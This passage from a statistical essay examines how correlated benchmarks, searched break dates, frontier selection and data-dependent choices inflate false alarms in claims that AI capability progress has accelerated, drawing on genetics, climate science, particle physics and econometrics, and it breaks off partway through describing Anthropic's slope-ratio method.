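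Nyholt (2004), in *A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium with Each Other*, calculated the effective number of tests as 1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − variance/*m*), using the variance of the eigenvalues. Li and Ji (2005), in *Adjusting Multiple Testing in Multilocus Analyses Using the Eigenvalues of a Correlation Matrix*, counted 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1, then added the fractional part of every eigenvalue. Galwey (2009), in *A New Measure of the Effective Number of Tests*, summed the square roots of the eigenvalues, squared the result and divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. Krakauer used the participation ratio, the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares.

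| Count, at *r* = 0.6 | Ten indicators | Forty indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Li and Ji | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Galwey | 6.8 | 21.9 |
| Nyholt | 6.8 | 26.0 |
| Divisor that makes Bonferroni exact at 5% | 6.0 | 16 |

The counts differ because they measure different things. The first measures the precision of an average, while the three genetic counts estimate the number by which to divide the significance level. The last row gives the correct divisor when the errors follow a bell curve. For forty indicators, Li and Ji's count is the closest to it, while Nyholt's and Galwey's are too cautious. An analyst who used 1.6 as the divisor for ten indicators would set the cut-off at 0.032 and run a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, three times the intended rate. The 1.6 is relevant when weighing a claim that ten benchmarks agree,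 but it doesn't justify a more lenient correction.

### False alarms that come in clusters

A one-factor model shows what correlation does to the false alarms themselves. If no indicator has accelerated, the standardised error of indicator *i* is

√*r* × *Z* + √(1 − *r*) × *e*ᵢ

where *Z* is luck that all the indicators share, *e*ᵢ is luck that belongs to one of them, and both follow the standard bell curve. *Z* might stand for an unusually strong batch of models that came out just after the break date. The analyst tests ten indicators at the 5% level with no correction.

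| Correlation *r* | At least one false alarm | Five or more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.006% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The average number of false alarms is 0.5 in every row, because each indicator still has a 5% chance of one. At *r* = 0.6, each indicator's chance is about 0.5% when *Z* is at its average of zero, but 44% when *Z* is 2. Most of the time, no indicator gives a false alarm. In the roughly one case in 44 where *Z* exceeds 2, several usually do at once. All ten give false alarms together about once in a thousand times, which would be practically impossible with independent errors.

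Correlated errors change how to read the ten example p-values, five of which are below 0.05. Chance would produce five or more about once in 16,000 times if the errors were independent, but about once in 37 times at *r* = 0.6. The result is still some evidence against the global null, the hypothesis that no indicator has accelerated, but chance produces it roughly 400 times more often than the calculation assuming independence suggests. To judge how persuasive it is that "half the benchmarks have sped up", an observer has to know how strongly the benchmarks' errors are correlated.

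Correlation also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. With ten indicators and a cut-off of 0.005 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm drops from 4.9% at *r* = 0 to 3.2% at *r* = 0.6.

### The false discovery rate under dependence

The original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee required each unchanged indicator's error to be independent of the others. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) showed that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, learning that an unchanged indicator has a high estimate must never make high estimates on the other indicators less likely. Intuitively, a false alarm then tends to occur when the analyst is also flagging many other indicators, so it makes up a smaller share of all flags.

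Lei (2026) explains in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that, for one-sided tests with bell-curve errors, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below its target if every unchanged indicator has a non-negative correlation with every other indicator. Krakauer's ten positive correlations suggest that benchmarks meet this condition, at least approximately. It could fail if companies moved effort from one skill to another, so that good luck on one benchmark went with bad luck on another. Lei constructed cases where the unchanged indicators correlate positively with each other but negatively with the accelerating ones. In the worst of them, a 10% target produced an FDR of about 15%. These cases use very large numbers of tests arranged to inflate the FDR, so the 15% figure does not predict the FDR for a dozen benchmarks.

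Testing for a change in *either* direction weakens the assurance further. Lei reports that in 2026 Dobriban found a counterexample to statisticians' long-standing conjecture that two-sided tests with bell-curve errors always keep the FDR within its target. In the counterexample, the target was 1% and the FDR was just over 1.04%.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a correction that works under any dependence. The analyst divides the FDR level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* before running the usual procedure. To see where the divisor comes from, suppose the procedure is run at level *q* without the correction, and the range of p-values from 0 to *q* is split into *m* equal steps. An unchanged indicator's p-value lands in each step with probability *q*/*m*. If it lands in step *j* and the analyst flags the indicator, the procedure must have flagged at least *j* indicators in total, so this one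 makes up at most 1/*j* of them. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore at most *q*/*m* times the sum of 1/*j* over all *m* steps. Adding up over the unchanged indicators, of which there are at most *m*, shows that the FDR is at most *q* times that sum, so dividing the level by the sum keeps the FDR at or below *q*.

For ten indicators, the full correction divides the level by 2.93, so a 10% level becomes 3.4%. Only one indicator in the example set then passes (p = 0.003), compared with five under the ordinary procedure. At a 5% level, none passes. That is a large loss of detections for protection that analysts may not need. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), the distributions that make the full correction necessary are far from bell-shaped, and the ordinary procedure rarely performs that badly in practice.

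Correlation also makes the false share in a single analysis vary more around its average, the FDR. In an extreme case, ten indicators have identical errors and none has accelerated, so all ten p-values are equal. At a 10% level, the procedure then flags all ten indicators 10% of the time and none the other 90%. If instead five have unmistakably accelerated and the other five share one error, the procedure flags only the five that accelerated 90% of the time and all ten 10% of the time. The FDR is then 5%, although the false share in any single analysis is either 0% or 50%.

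*Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) reports the same effect under much milder correlation. Sun simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, a tenth of which had real effects, with a 10% target for the false share. With independent errors, the false share averaged 9% and had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. When the typical correlation between errors was only 0.1, the average hardly moved, but the standard deviation rose to about 5 points. Sun traces this spread to an exact relation between shared luck and the false share. If luck puts twice the expected number of p-values from tests with no real effect below the procedure's final cut-off, the false share doubles too. Good and bad luck nearly cancel over many data sets, but there is only one history of AI progress, so someone judging it can't rely on the average.

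### Resampling, and a precedent from climate science

Instead of assuming a value for *r*, an analyst can let the data supply the correlation. Westfall and Young (1993) developed this approach in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*. For AI benchmarks it could work as follows:

1. Fit a straight line with no break to each benchmark, and record how far each model falls from each line.
2. Shuffle the models among the release dates, keeping each model's full set of departures together.
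3. Add the shuffled departures back to the lines, test every benchmark for acceleration, and note the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the value that only 5% of the smallest p-values fall below as the cut-off.

The shuffled data contain no acceleration, but each model's scores stay together, so the correlation between indicators remains. In the one-factor model with ten indicators and *r* = 0.6, the cut-off would be about 0.0083 instead of Bonferroni's 0.005. Once an indicator passes, the analyst can repeat the calculation with the remaining indicators, as in Holm's procedure. In the example set, the p-value of 0.003 passes and 0.012 is slightly above the next cut-off of about 0.009, so still only one indicator passes.

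Real benchmark data complicate this procedure. Step 2 requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks had only 42% of the scores, and only 96 of the 548 model configurations in Zhu's data had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Shuffling also treats successive models as interchangeable, which is doubtful when one is a small upgrade of another. An analyst who tracks only the frontier must identify the record-setting models again after each shuffle.

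Climate scientists have worked on this problem for over forty years, because they often test thousands of points on a map, for example to see where the weather follows El Niño. Neighbouring points share their weather, so false alarms form patches that look like real patterns. Livezey and Chen (1983), in *Statistical Field Significance and Its Determination by Monte Carlo Techniques*, asked whether the map as a whole showed more than chance would produce, which they called field significance. They replaced the climate index with random numbers, left the weather maps intact, and measured how much of the map came out significant. Because of the shared weather, far more than 5% of a map could come out significant by chance alone.

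A field significance test shows only whether there is a signal somewhere on the map. Wilks (2016), in *"The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Grid Points"*, complained that researchers were still marking every point with a p-value below 0.05 and interpreting the patches. Wilks recommended the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead, after it worked well under spatial correlation in simulations on artificial maps with a known answer. It was too cautious under that correlation, so Wilks suggested running it at 10% to get a 5% chance of any false alarm on a map with no signal.

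The general lesson applies to AI better than doubling the level does, because correlation on a map fades with distance, while a strong model can lift every benchmark at once. With ten indicators correlated at *r* = 0.6 and no acceleration, the smallest p-value alone falls below 0.01, its cut-off at the 10% level, about 6% of the time. Doubling the level from 5% to 10% therefore pushes the false-alarm rate above 5%.

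### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

The one-factor model is a simplification, but benchmark scores come close to fitting it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Burnham interpreted it as general capability.

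The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which require many steps with tools, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, reports similar specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images.

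If all the correlations are equal, the effective number of indicators is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance. That share is one half for Epoch AI's 39 benchmarks, so they count as about two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, which gives a count of 1.3. These shares include the indicators' shared rise over time. When Krakauer removed it, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which raises the count only from 1.1 to 1.3.

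Zhu made a similar adjustment on twelve benchmarks. A standard test supported keeping only one factor, but Zhu extracted three to see how far the first dominated. Removing the release-date trend reduced the first factor's share of the three factors' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall. A single index still missed some information. Three factors explained 81% of the variance in four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, while a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. The simple average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. Extra benchmarks therefore add some information, but much less than their number implies.

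The correlation between benchmarks may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds up, agreement between benchmarks will be stronger evidence than it has been so far.

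Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on them all at once because customers want them all. Burnham thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The two worlds produce nearly the same correlations, so the effective number is low in both. But in a contingent world, a company could speed up coding while the rest stayed on trend, and an average over all benchmarks would largely miss it.

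### Whether the ECI and the time horizon share an artefact

Besides the random errors discussed so far, indicators can share a *systematic* error, which pushes them all in the same direction every time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that such an error may explain why the ECI and METR's time horizon both seem to accelerate in 2024.

The argument turns on discrimination, which is how steeply a benchmark's score rises as models improve. The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark from

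score = S-curve of *a* × (capability − difficulty)

where *a* is the benchmark's discrimination. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the very things those models are good at. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. On this account, the new benchmarks tilted the index toward the strengths of the new models, and their gains in general capability look larger than they were.

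METR's task set has a similar division. The easiest quarter is mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a different collection. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to succeed. If a model's success rate on one step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate on a chain of 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 67%. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds the bend in the time horizon at about that point.

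Some of Epoch AI's other results fit this explanation. WeirdML, the only measure that did not accelerate, is a single benchmark with lower discrimination. Discrimination changed less in Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks, and the trend in that index seems to Lewis to bend less than the trend in the full ECI.

Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, with good reason. The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination, so a rise in discrimination alone should not distort the index. Distortion would require either a change in the kind of skill being measured or S-curves that differ in shape between benchmarks, and the ECI assumes their shapes are the same. Lewis also points out that newer benchmarks may really have higher discrimination, with the index handling this correctly. Older ones may appear to have lower discrimination only because evaluators ran them mostly on recent models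 that already scored close to full marks. The 2024 cutoff was also arbitrary, and Lewis looked up some of the missing release dates by hand.

One reader of the post replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with its criticisms. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, since steady gains on an index like the ECI correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. The data support this argument. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A third reader suggested testing the claim by refitting the index using only benchmarks that are older than the model they score. Lewis expected the acceleration to weaken only mildly under this test and would not take this as proof that it was real, but said that if it disappeared, that would be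 much stronger evidence against it.

Resampling would not catch this kind of error. Shuffling the models leaves the benchmarks as they are, so the test would correctly detect a bend even if the bend came from the scale. Whether or not Lewis is right about 2024, the second reader's point means the ECI and the time horizon should count as little more than one indicator. Revenue is a more independent check because it does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions, though it can accelerate for reasons other than AI progress.

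## Searching for the break date

The corrections described so far count each indicator as one test, which is right only if the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data. More often, someone looks at a chart and tests for a break where the line seems to bend. A series with twenty possible break dates then involves twenty tests, and readers see only the most impressive result. Even a short list of candidate dates somewhat raises the chance of a false positive (Anthropic considered three breakpoints for the AECI).

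A Bonferroni correction for twenty tests would be too strict, though. Moving the break by a month barely changes the fitted lines, so tests at neighbouring dates nearly always give the same result. The right correction is for somewhere between one and twenty independent tests.

### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for a particle whose mass nobody knows. A new particle would appear as a bump, meaning more collisions at one energy than expected from the smooth background. They scan a wide range of energies, and a wide enough range will contain some bumps by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect.

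Physicists deal with this by quoting two p-values. The local p-value is the probability that the background alone would produce such a large excess at that particular energy. The global p-value is the probability that it would produce one anywhere in the range. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. Physicists usually convert p-values into sigmas (σ), the number of standard errors above zero that would give the same one-sided p-value. A p-value of 0.023 is 2σ, and the usual standard for a discovery, 5σ, is a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million.

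The Higgs boson signal passed this test. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reports that the ATLAS experiment at CERN found it with a local significance of 5.9σ. Allowing for the whole search range reduced that to 5.1σ, which corresponds to a trials factor of about 100.

ATLAS reported a later bump in December 2015, an excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV. The local significance was about 3.9σ, a chance of 1 in 20,000, but the global significance was only about 2σ. A second experiment, CMS, saw a weaker excess at about the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. By August 2016 both experiments had collected roughly four times as much new data, and the bump had disappeared.

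The most direct way to find a global p-value is to simulate many experiments that contain only background, and record the largest bump in each. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, point out that this takes about ten million simulations for a 5σ result. They proposed a shortcut that needs about a hundred. For each simulation, the analyst plots the test statistic against the mass and counts how often the curve rises through some low level. Theory then gives the number of crossings at any higher level. In the simplest case, the result is

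trials factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × *N* × *Z*

where *Z* is the local significance in sigmas and *N* is the effective number of independent regions in the search range. In their example *N* was 5.6, so the trials factor was about 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ. It grows with *Z* because the analyst also adjusts the mass within each region to fit the peak of the fluctuation.

Guessing the factor is risky. The proponents of a claimed particle at 151 GeV simply multiplied their p-value by 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated the factor and found that it was about 12.

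"Elsewhere" could mean one chart, all the charts in a research programme, or everything a laboratory does. Grosso and colleagues accept that nobody corrects for the widest of these, but think a global p-value is incomplete unless the analyst states which one it covers. An analyst of AI trends who searched ten indicators for a break at any date since 2023 would have to correct for the dates as well as the indicators.

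### A parameter with no true value

If an indicator's slope has never changed, it has no true break date, and the best-fitting date just reflects noise. This violates an assumption of the usual theory for comparing a simple model with a more complicated one, which is that every parameter has a true value that the estimate approaches as data accumulate.

The statistician R. B. Davies worked out how to handle such cases in 1977 and 1987, and Gross and Vitells built on those results. Imagine testing for a slope change at every possible date and plotting the *z*-score (the estimated change divided by its standard error) against the date. If the curve is above some level anywhere, it either started above that level or crossed it on the way up. This gives

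global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected number of upward crossings

and the two sides are almost equal when the p-value is small. Grosso and colleagues report one of Davies's examples, in which a line could change slope at an unknown point. A test that ignored the search had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 20.8%.

For an idealised AI indicator, the number of crossings has a simple formula. Suppose the data are evenly spaced, their errors are independent and of known size, and the lines before and after the break meet. The analyst searches the middle 70% of the record, because slopes near either end would rest on very little data. The expected number of crossings is then about 0.48 × e^(−*z*²/2). (The 0.48 is √3 × ln(0.85/0.15) divided by 2π.)

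The earlier rise of 3 points a year had a *z*-score of 2 and a p-value of 0.023 for a date chosen in advance. If the analyst searched for the date, the global p-value is about 0.087, so the rise is no longer significant at 5%. Searching also makes real accelerations harder to detect, because it raises the cut-off for *z* from 1.64 to 2.25. The chance of detecting a true rise of 3 points a year falls from 64% to roughly 50%.

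The table applies the same formula to the five smallest p-values in the example set, as if an analyst had found each one by searching for the break date.

| Local p-value | Global p-value | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.014 | 4.7 |
| 0.012 | 0.049 | 4.1 |
| 0.021 | 0.081 | 3.9 |
| 0.034 | 0.124 | 3.7 |
| 0.048 | 0.168 | 3.5 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% flagged all five of these indicators with the unadjusted p-values. With the global p-values it flags none. The smallest is 0.014, above its cut-off of 0.01. The trials factor that removed these findings is only about 4, which is very small by the standards of particle physics.

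### Critical values for a searched date

Economists usually test for a break with an F statistic, which measures how much better the data fit when the coefficients can change at a given date. If the date is unknown, they compute F at every candidate date and keep the largest value. Andrews published critical values for this maximum in 1993. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives a corrected table. When one coefficient can change, the 5% critical value for a date fixed in advance is 3.84. Searching the middle 20% of the record raises it to 6.40, the middle 70% to 8.68, and the middle 90% to 9.71.

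At a fixed date, a statistic of 8.68 would have a p-value of about 0.003. Searching the middle 70% therefore requires about the same adjustment as a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests. If a long series had no break, someone who searched that range and still used 3.84 would report one about 40% of the time.

These critical values don't apply to a bend in an AI trend. Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, explains that their derivation requires explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout the record, but the explanatory variable in a trend line is the calendar date, which always rises. For a bend in a trend with independent errors, Davies's formula gives a critical value of about 6.4, so Andrews's 8.68 would be too strict.

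Other features of AI data push the critical value back up. With ten frontier models, the noise is hard to estimate, so even a test at a break date fixed in advance requires an F of 5.59 instead of 3.84. The errors may also persist from one model to the next or vary in size. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values performed poorly when variables were highly persistent or the error variance was uneven, while critical values simulated from the data's own errors performed well.

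### How economists argued over 1929 and 1973

In the 1980s, economists disagreed about whether a recession permanently lowers a country's output. If output has a unit root, each quarter's growth starts from wherever the last quarter ended, so a shock shifts the whole future path. The alternative is that output returns to a fixed trend line.

Perron (1989), in *Great crash, oil price shock and unit root hypothesis*, argued that tests had favoured the unit root because they ignored breaks in the trend. Perron allowed a single break, which was a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash for the long historical series and a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock for quarterly post-war US gross national product (GNP). With these breaks included, Perron rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 historical series and for post-war GNP.

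Perron treated the two dates as known, arguing that the crash and the oil shock came from outside the data. Critics replied that economists had chosen those events after seeing what happened to output.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much searching for the break date mattered. He fitted a model with no break to 158 quarters of GNP, then created 1,000 artificial histories by drawing at random from the model's errors. In each history, he computed an F statistic for a change of level and slope at every possible date and kept the largest. The largest F statistic in the real data was 6.14, for a break in early 1950.

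| Method | 5% critical value | p-value of the 1950 break |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, date fixed | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| Simulation, date fixed | 5.5 (mid-sample) | 0.5% |
| Simulation, date searched | 10.2 | over 40% |

An analyst who searched all the dates and used the textbook critical value would have found a break in 98% of these histories, although none contained one. Andrews's later table would not have helped much, mainly because GNP is so persistent. On the same scale, its critical value for a search of the middle 90% of the record is only 6.4.

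Christiano also tested the 1973 break, which had a textbook p-value of 4.5%. The p-value rose to between 40% and 60% if economists had picked 1973 from the years 1973 to 1978, and to between 60% and 75% if they had picked it from the whole decade. The correct figure depends on where the idea of 1973 came from, because a researcher who looked at only a few dates may have got the idea from a colleague who had looked at all of them.

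Analysts who place an AI break in 2024 face the same difficulty. Many of them had already seen charts that bend in 2024 when they chose the date, even if they can also justify it by an outside event, the arrival of reasoning models that September. The date can safely be treated as fixed in advance only when it is tested on data that arrived after someone named it.

Later work overturned part of Perron's result. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, re-ran the tests with estimated break dates. They found weaker evidence against the unit root than Perron had for many of the series, but stronger evidence against it for several others, including industrial production and real GNP. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses*, also treated the date as unknown, and could not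 reject the unit root for five of seven countries, including the United States. But Perron (1997), in *Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables*, tried several ways of selecting the date and confirmed most of the original rejections.

So allowing for the search did not settle the dispute, partly because the answer also depends on which no-break model is assumed. *Is there a trend break in US GNP* simulated economies in which wars and depressions had large but temporary effects. The Zivot-Andrews test often misclassified these effects as breaks in the trend. An AI indicator could produce the same error if a few unusually strong releases lifted it for a year before it returned to its old trend.

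### A break detector for AI progress

Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations in AI capabilities and tested it on artificial data. They simulated models whose capabilities rose at a constant rate until a set date and at a faster constant rate afterwards, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate throughout. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100% to be informative.

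The detector received only the scores. It used them to estimate each model's capability in the same way as the ECI. It then fitted a line with one break to these estimates, focusing on frontier models, and estimated the break date as part of the fit. If the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, the detector reported an acceleration.

The method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

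Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely reported one in 38% of runs on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They concluded that the detector is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate, but that people should combine it with other evidence. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest borrowing better ones from research on time series and sequential testing.

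A 38% false-alarm rate makes an alarm fairly weak evidence. Even if the detector never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who gave a doubling a 20% chance before the alarm should give it about 40% afterwards.

The threshold is one likely reason for the high rate. A slope ratio of 2 can be strong evidence when many models lie on both sides of the break, and almost none when only a handful lie after it, but the detector applies the same threshold in both cases. Ho and colleagues use a threshold of 2 for the real data but mention only "a certain threshold" for the simulations, so it is unclear whether the two match. If they do, it is odd that the detector found true doublings so reliably, since an unbiased estimate of a ratio of 2 would fall below the threshold about half the time.

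They promise a detailed analysis of false alarms in an appendix, but the appendix describes only how they generated the data and which settings they varied. Some of those settings differ from the main text. For example, in the narrower scenario, 10% of models speed up in the appendix and 25% in the main text. According to the appendix, the simulated errors follow a bell curve, but three of four statistical tests rejected that shape for the real errors. The false-alarm rate on real data could therefore be higher or lower than 38%.

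On the historical data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. If the simulations also used a threshold of 2, chance alone would produce a ratio of 1.95 or higher in at least 14% of simulated histories. So although the estimated change is large, this result alone is weak evidence of an acceleration.

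Running such a detector every month further raises the chance of a false alarm, because each run is another chance to find a break that isn't there. Grosso and colleagues call this a "look-elsewhen" effect and consider it modest at the 5σ threshold used in physics. It matters more at the 5% significance level. In a simple two-sided test of an average, checking after each of ten equal batches of data raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

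### Why frontier data need special care

Most claims of acceleration concern the frontier, and selecting only record-setting models breaks the usual assumptions about errors in several ways.

A model can reach the frontier through real ability, luck on the tests, or both, so frontier models' scores overstate their ability on average. Their errors also depend on each other. Suppose the trend gains 6 points a year and one model scores 3 points too high by luck. An ordinary model will not beat that record for another six months, which leaves a gap in the data, and any model that beats it sooner has to be lucky too. Plotting the best score so far for every month makes the dependence worse, because it repeats one model's error until the next record.

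The frontier score also depends on how many models are released, because the best of 20 will usually have had more luck than the best of 5. If luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 5 equally capable models scores 2.3 points above their true level on average, and the best of 20 scores 3.7 points above. If companies went from releasing 5 such models in a period to releasing 20, the frontier would gain an extra 1.4 points, almost three months of progress at 6 points a year. An analyst could mistake this for an acceleration even though the models' underlying ability had stayed on its old trend.

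### Simulating the whole search

The resampling method described earlier for correlated benchmarks can reproduce all of these features, provided that it repeats everything the analyst did to the real data. At a 5% significance level it needs only thousands of runs, so there is no need for a shortcut like that of Gross and Vitells. For a single benchmark or index, it could go as follows:

1. Write down the scale, the start of the record, the permitted break dates and the test statistic. For example, the analyst might require at least three frontier models on each side of the break and use the largest *z*-score for an increase in slope.
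2. Run the search on the real frontier, and record the largest *z*-score.
3. Fit a straight line with no break to *all* the models, including those that set no record, and save each model's distance from the line.
4. Create an artificial history with the same release dates. Give each model its value on the straight line plus an error drawn from the saved distances. If models from the same family have similar errors, draw those errors together.
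5. Pick out the record-setting models again from the artificial scores.
6. Search the same range of dates, using the same rules, and record the largest *z*-score.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 about 10,000 times. The global p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest *z*-score is at least as high as the real one.

Step 3 uses all the models because the errors of frontier models already reflect the selection that step 5 is meant to reproduce. If frontier models follow a clearly different slope from all models, the analyst has to model the leading companies separately. For an index such as the ECI, it is better to simulate the underlying benchmark scores and refit the index each time, as Ho and colleagues did. If several series seem to share a break, the analyst has to simulate them together.

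The same procedure would correct the detector's threshold. Instead of a fixed ratio of 2, Ho and colleagues could use the ratio that only 5% of their no-acceleration runs exceed, calculated separately for each noise level and record length. The false-alarm rate would then be 5% in those simulated conditions. Detection would take longer than two to three months, and they could measure how much longer by re-running the simulations with a planted doubling.

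The result still depends on the no-break model, so more than one is worth trying. Christiano found that the p-value of the 1950 break was just over 40% under a model that returns to its trend and about 70% under one with a unit root. Ten frontier AI models are hardly enough to show which kind of error is right, so an acceleration that is significant only under independent errors should count for less than one that is significant under both.

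Physicists used an informal version of this test in the 1960s. Grosso and colleagues describe a computer program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real chart among a hundred charts simulated from a smooth curve with no bumps. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated charts as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

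## Analysis choices made after seeing the data

An analyst who searches twenty break dates can list them and correct for the search, but most other choices made after seeing the data leave no such list of alternatives. Suppose an analyst plots an indicator, thinks the early years look erratic, starts the record in 2023 instead of 2021, and runs a single test. The p-value is still too small if the analyst would have chosen a different starting year had the data looked different.

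*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) named this problem. A p-value compares the observed result with the results other data sets would have given if the null were true, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with those data sets. The test statistic *T*(*y*, *c*) depends on the data *y* and the analysis choices *c*. The textbook formula is right if the analyst fixed *c* in advance. If the choices depended on the data, *T*(*y*, *c*(*y*)) should be compared with *T*(*y*′, *c*(*y*′)), where *y*′ is a data set the null might have produced. The textbook formula instead uses *c*(*y*) for every *y*′, which makes large values look rarer than they are.

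Fishing differs from forking paths because it means running many analyses and reporting the best one, usually knowingly. A formal search for a break date also runs many analyses, but it follows a stated rule that anyone can repeat on simulated data. With forking paths, the analyst may have run only one analysis, in good faith, and have no others to disclose.

Choosing an analysis after seeing the data raises the false-alarm rate by an amount that depends on how many analyses were possible and how closely they agree. Suppose an indicator has not accelerated, and an analyst tests whichever of two benchmark sets bends more on the chart. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level nearly doubles. Two analyses of the same indicator usually share most of their error, and with a correlation of 0.9 the rate is only 6.8%. At the same correlation, it rises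 to about 11.5% with ten possible analyses and 19% with 128. These rates assume the worst case, in which the analyst always ends up choosing the analysis most favourable to finding acceleration.

### The choices in an acceleration claim

An analyst testing whether AI progress has accelerated must make at least seven choices. Even with only two options for each, there are 128 possible analyses. The table gives an example of each choice.

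| Choice | How it can matter |
|---|---|
| Scale | A time horizon that doubles every six months has a slope ratio of 4 in minutes and 1 in logarithms |
| Start of the record | Ho and colleagues' ratio fell from 1.95 to about 1.7 when they added data from before 2023 |
| Tasks or benchmarks | METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with its newer tasks and 165 with the older ones |
| Reasoning models | Epoch AI gave them their own line, and found 14 points a year against 6 for other models |
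| Shape of the curve | A sudden jump and a change of slope can fit the same few points equally well |
| Frontier | A model that barely beats the record may or may not count |
| Break date | Anthropic's slope ratio was 1.86 with one breakpoint and about 4.3 with another |

Forking paths are hard to spot because all of these options are reasonable. An analyst could defend any of them equally well afterwards.

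### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

The last example in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced in April and offered only to selected partners. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety.) Anthropic calculated the slope ratio as follows:

1. Join Epoch AI's public benchmark scores to Anthropic's own, and fit the AECI to all of them together. The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.
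2. Keep the highest-scoring configuration of each Claude model, since the same model can run with more or less reasoning.
3. Drop every model that did not set a new record.
4. Choose a breakpoint, fit one line before it and one after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

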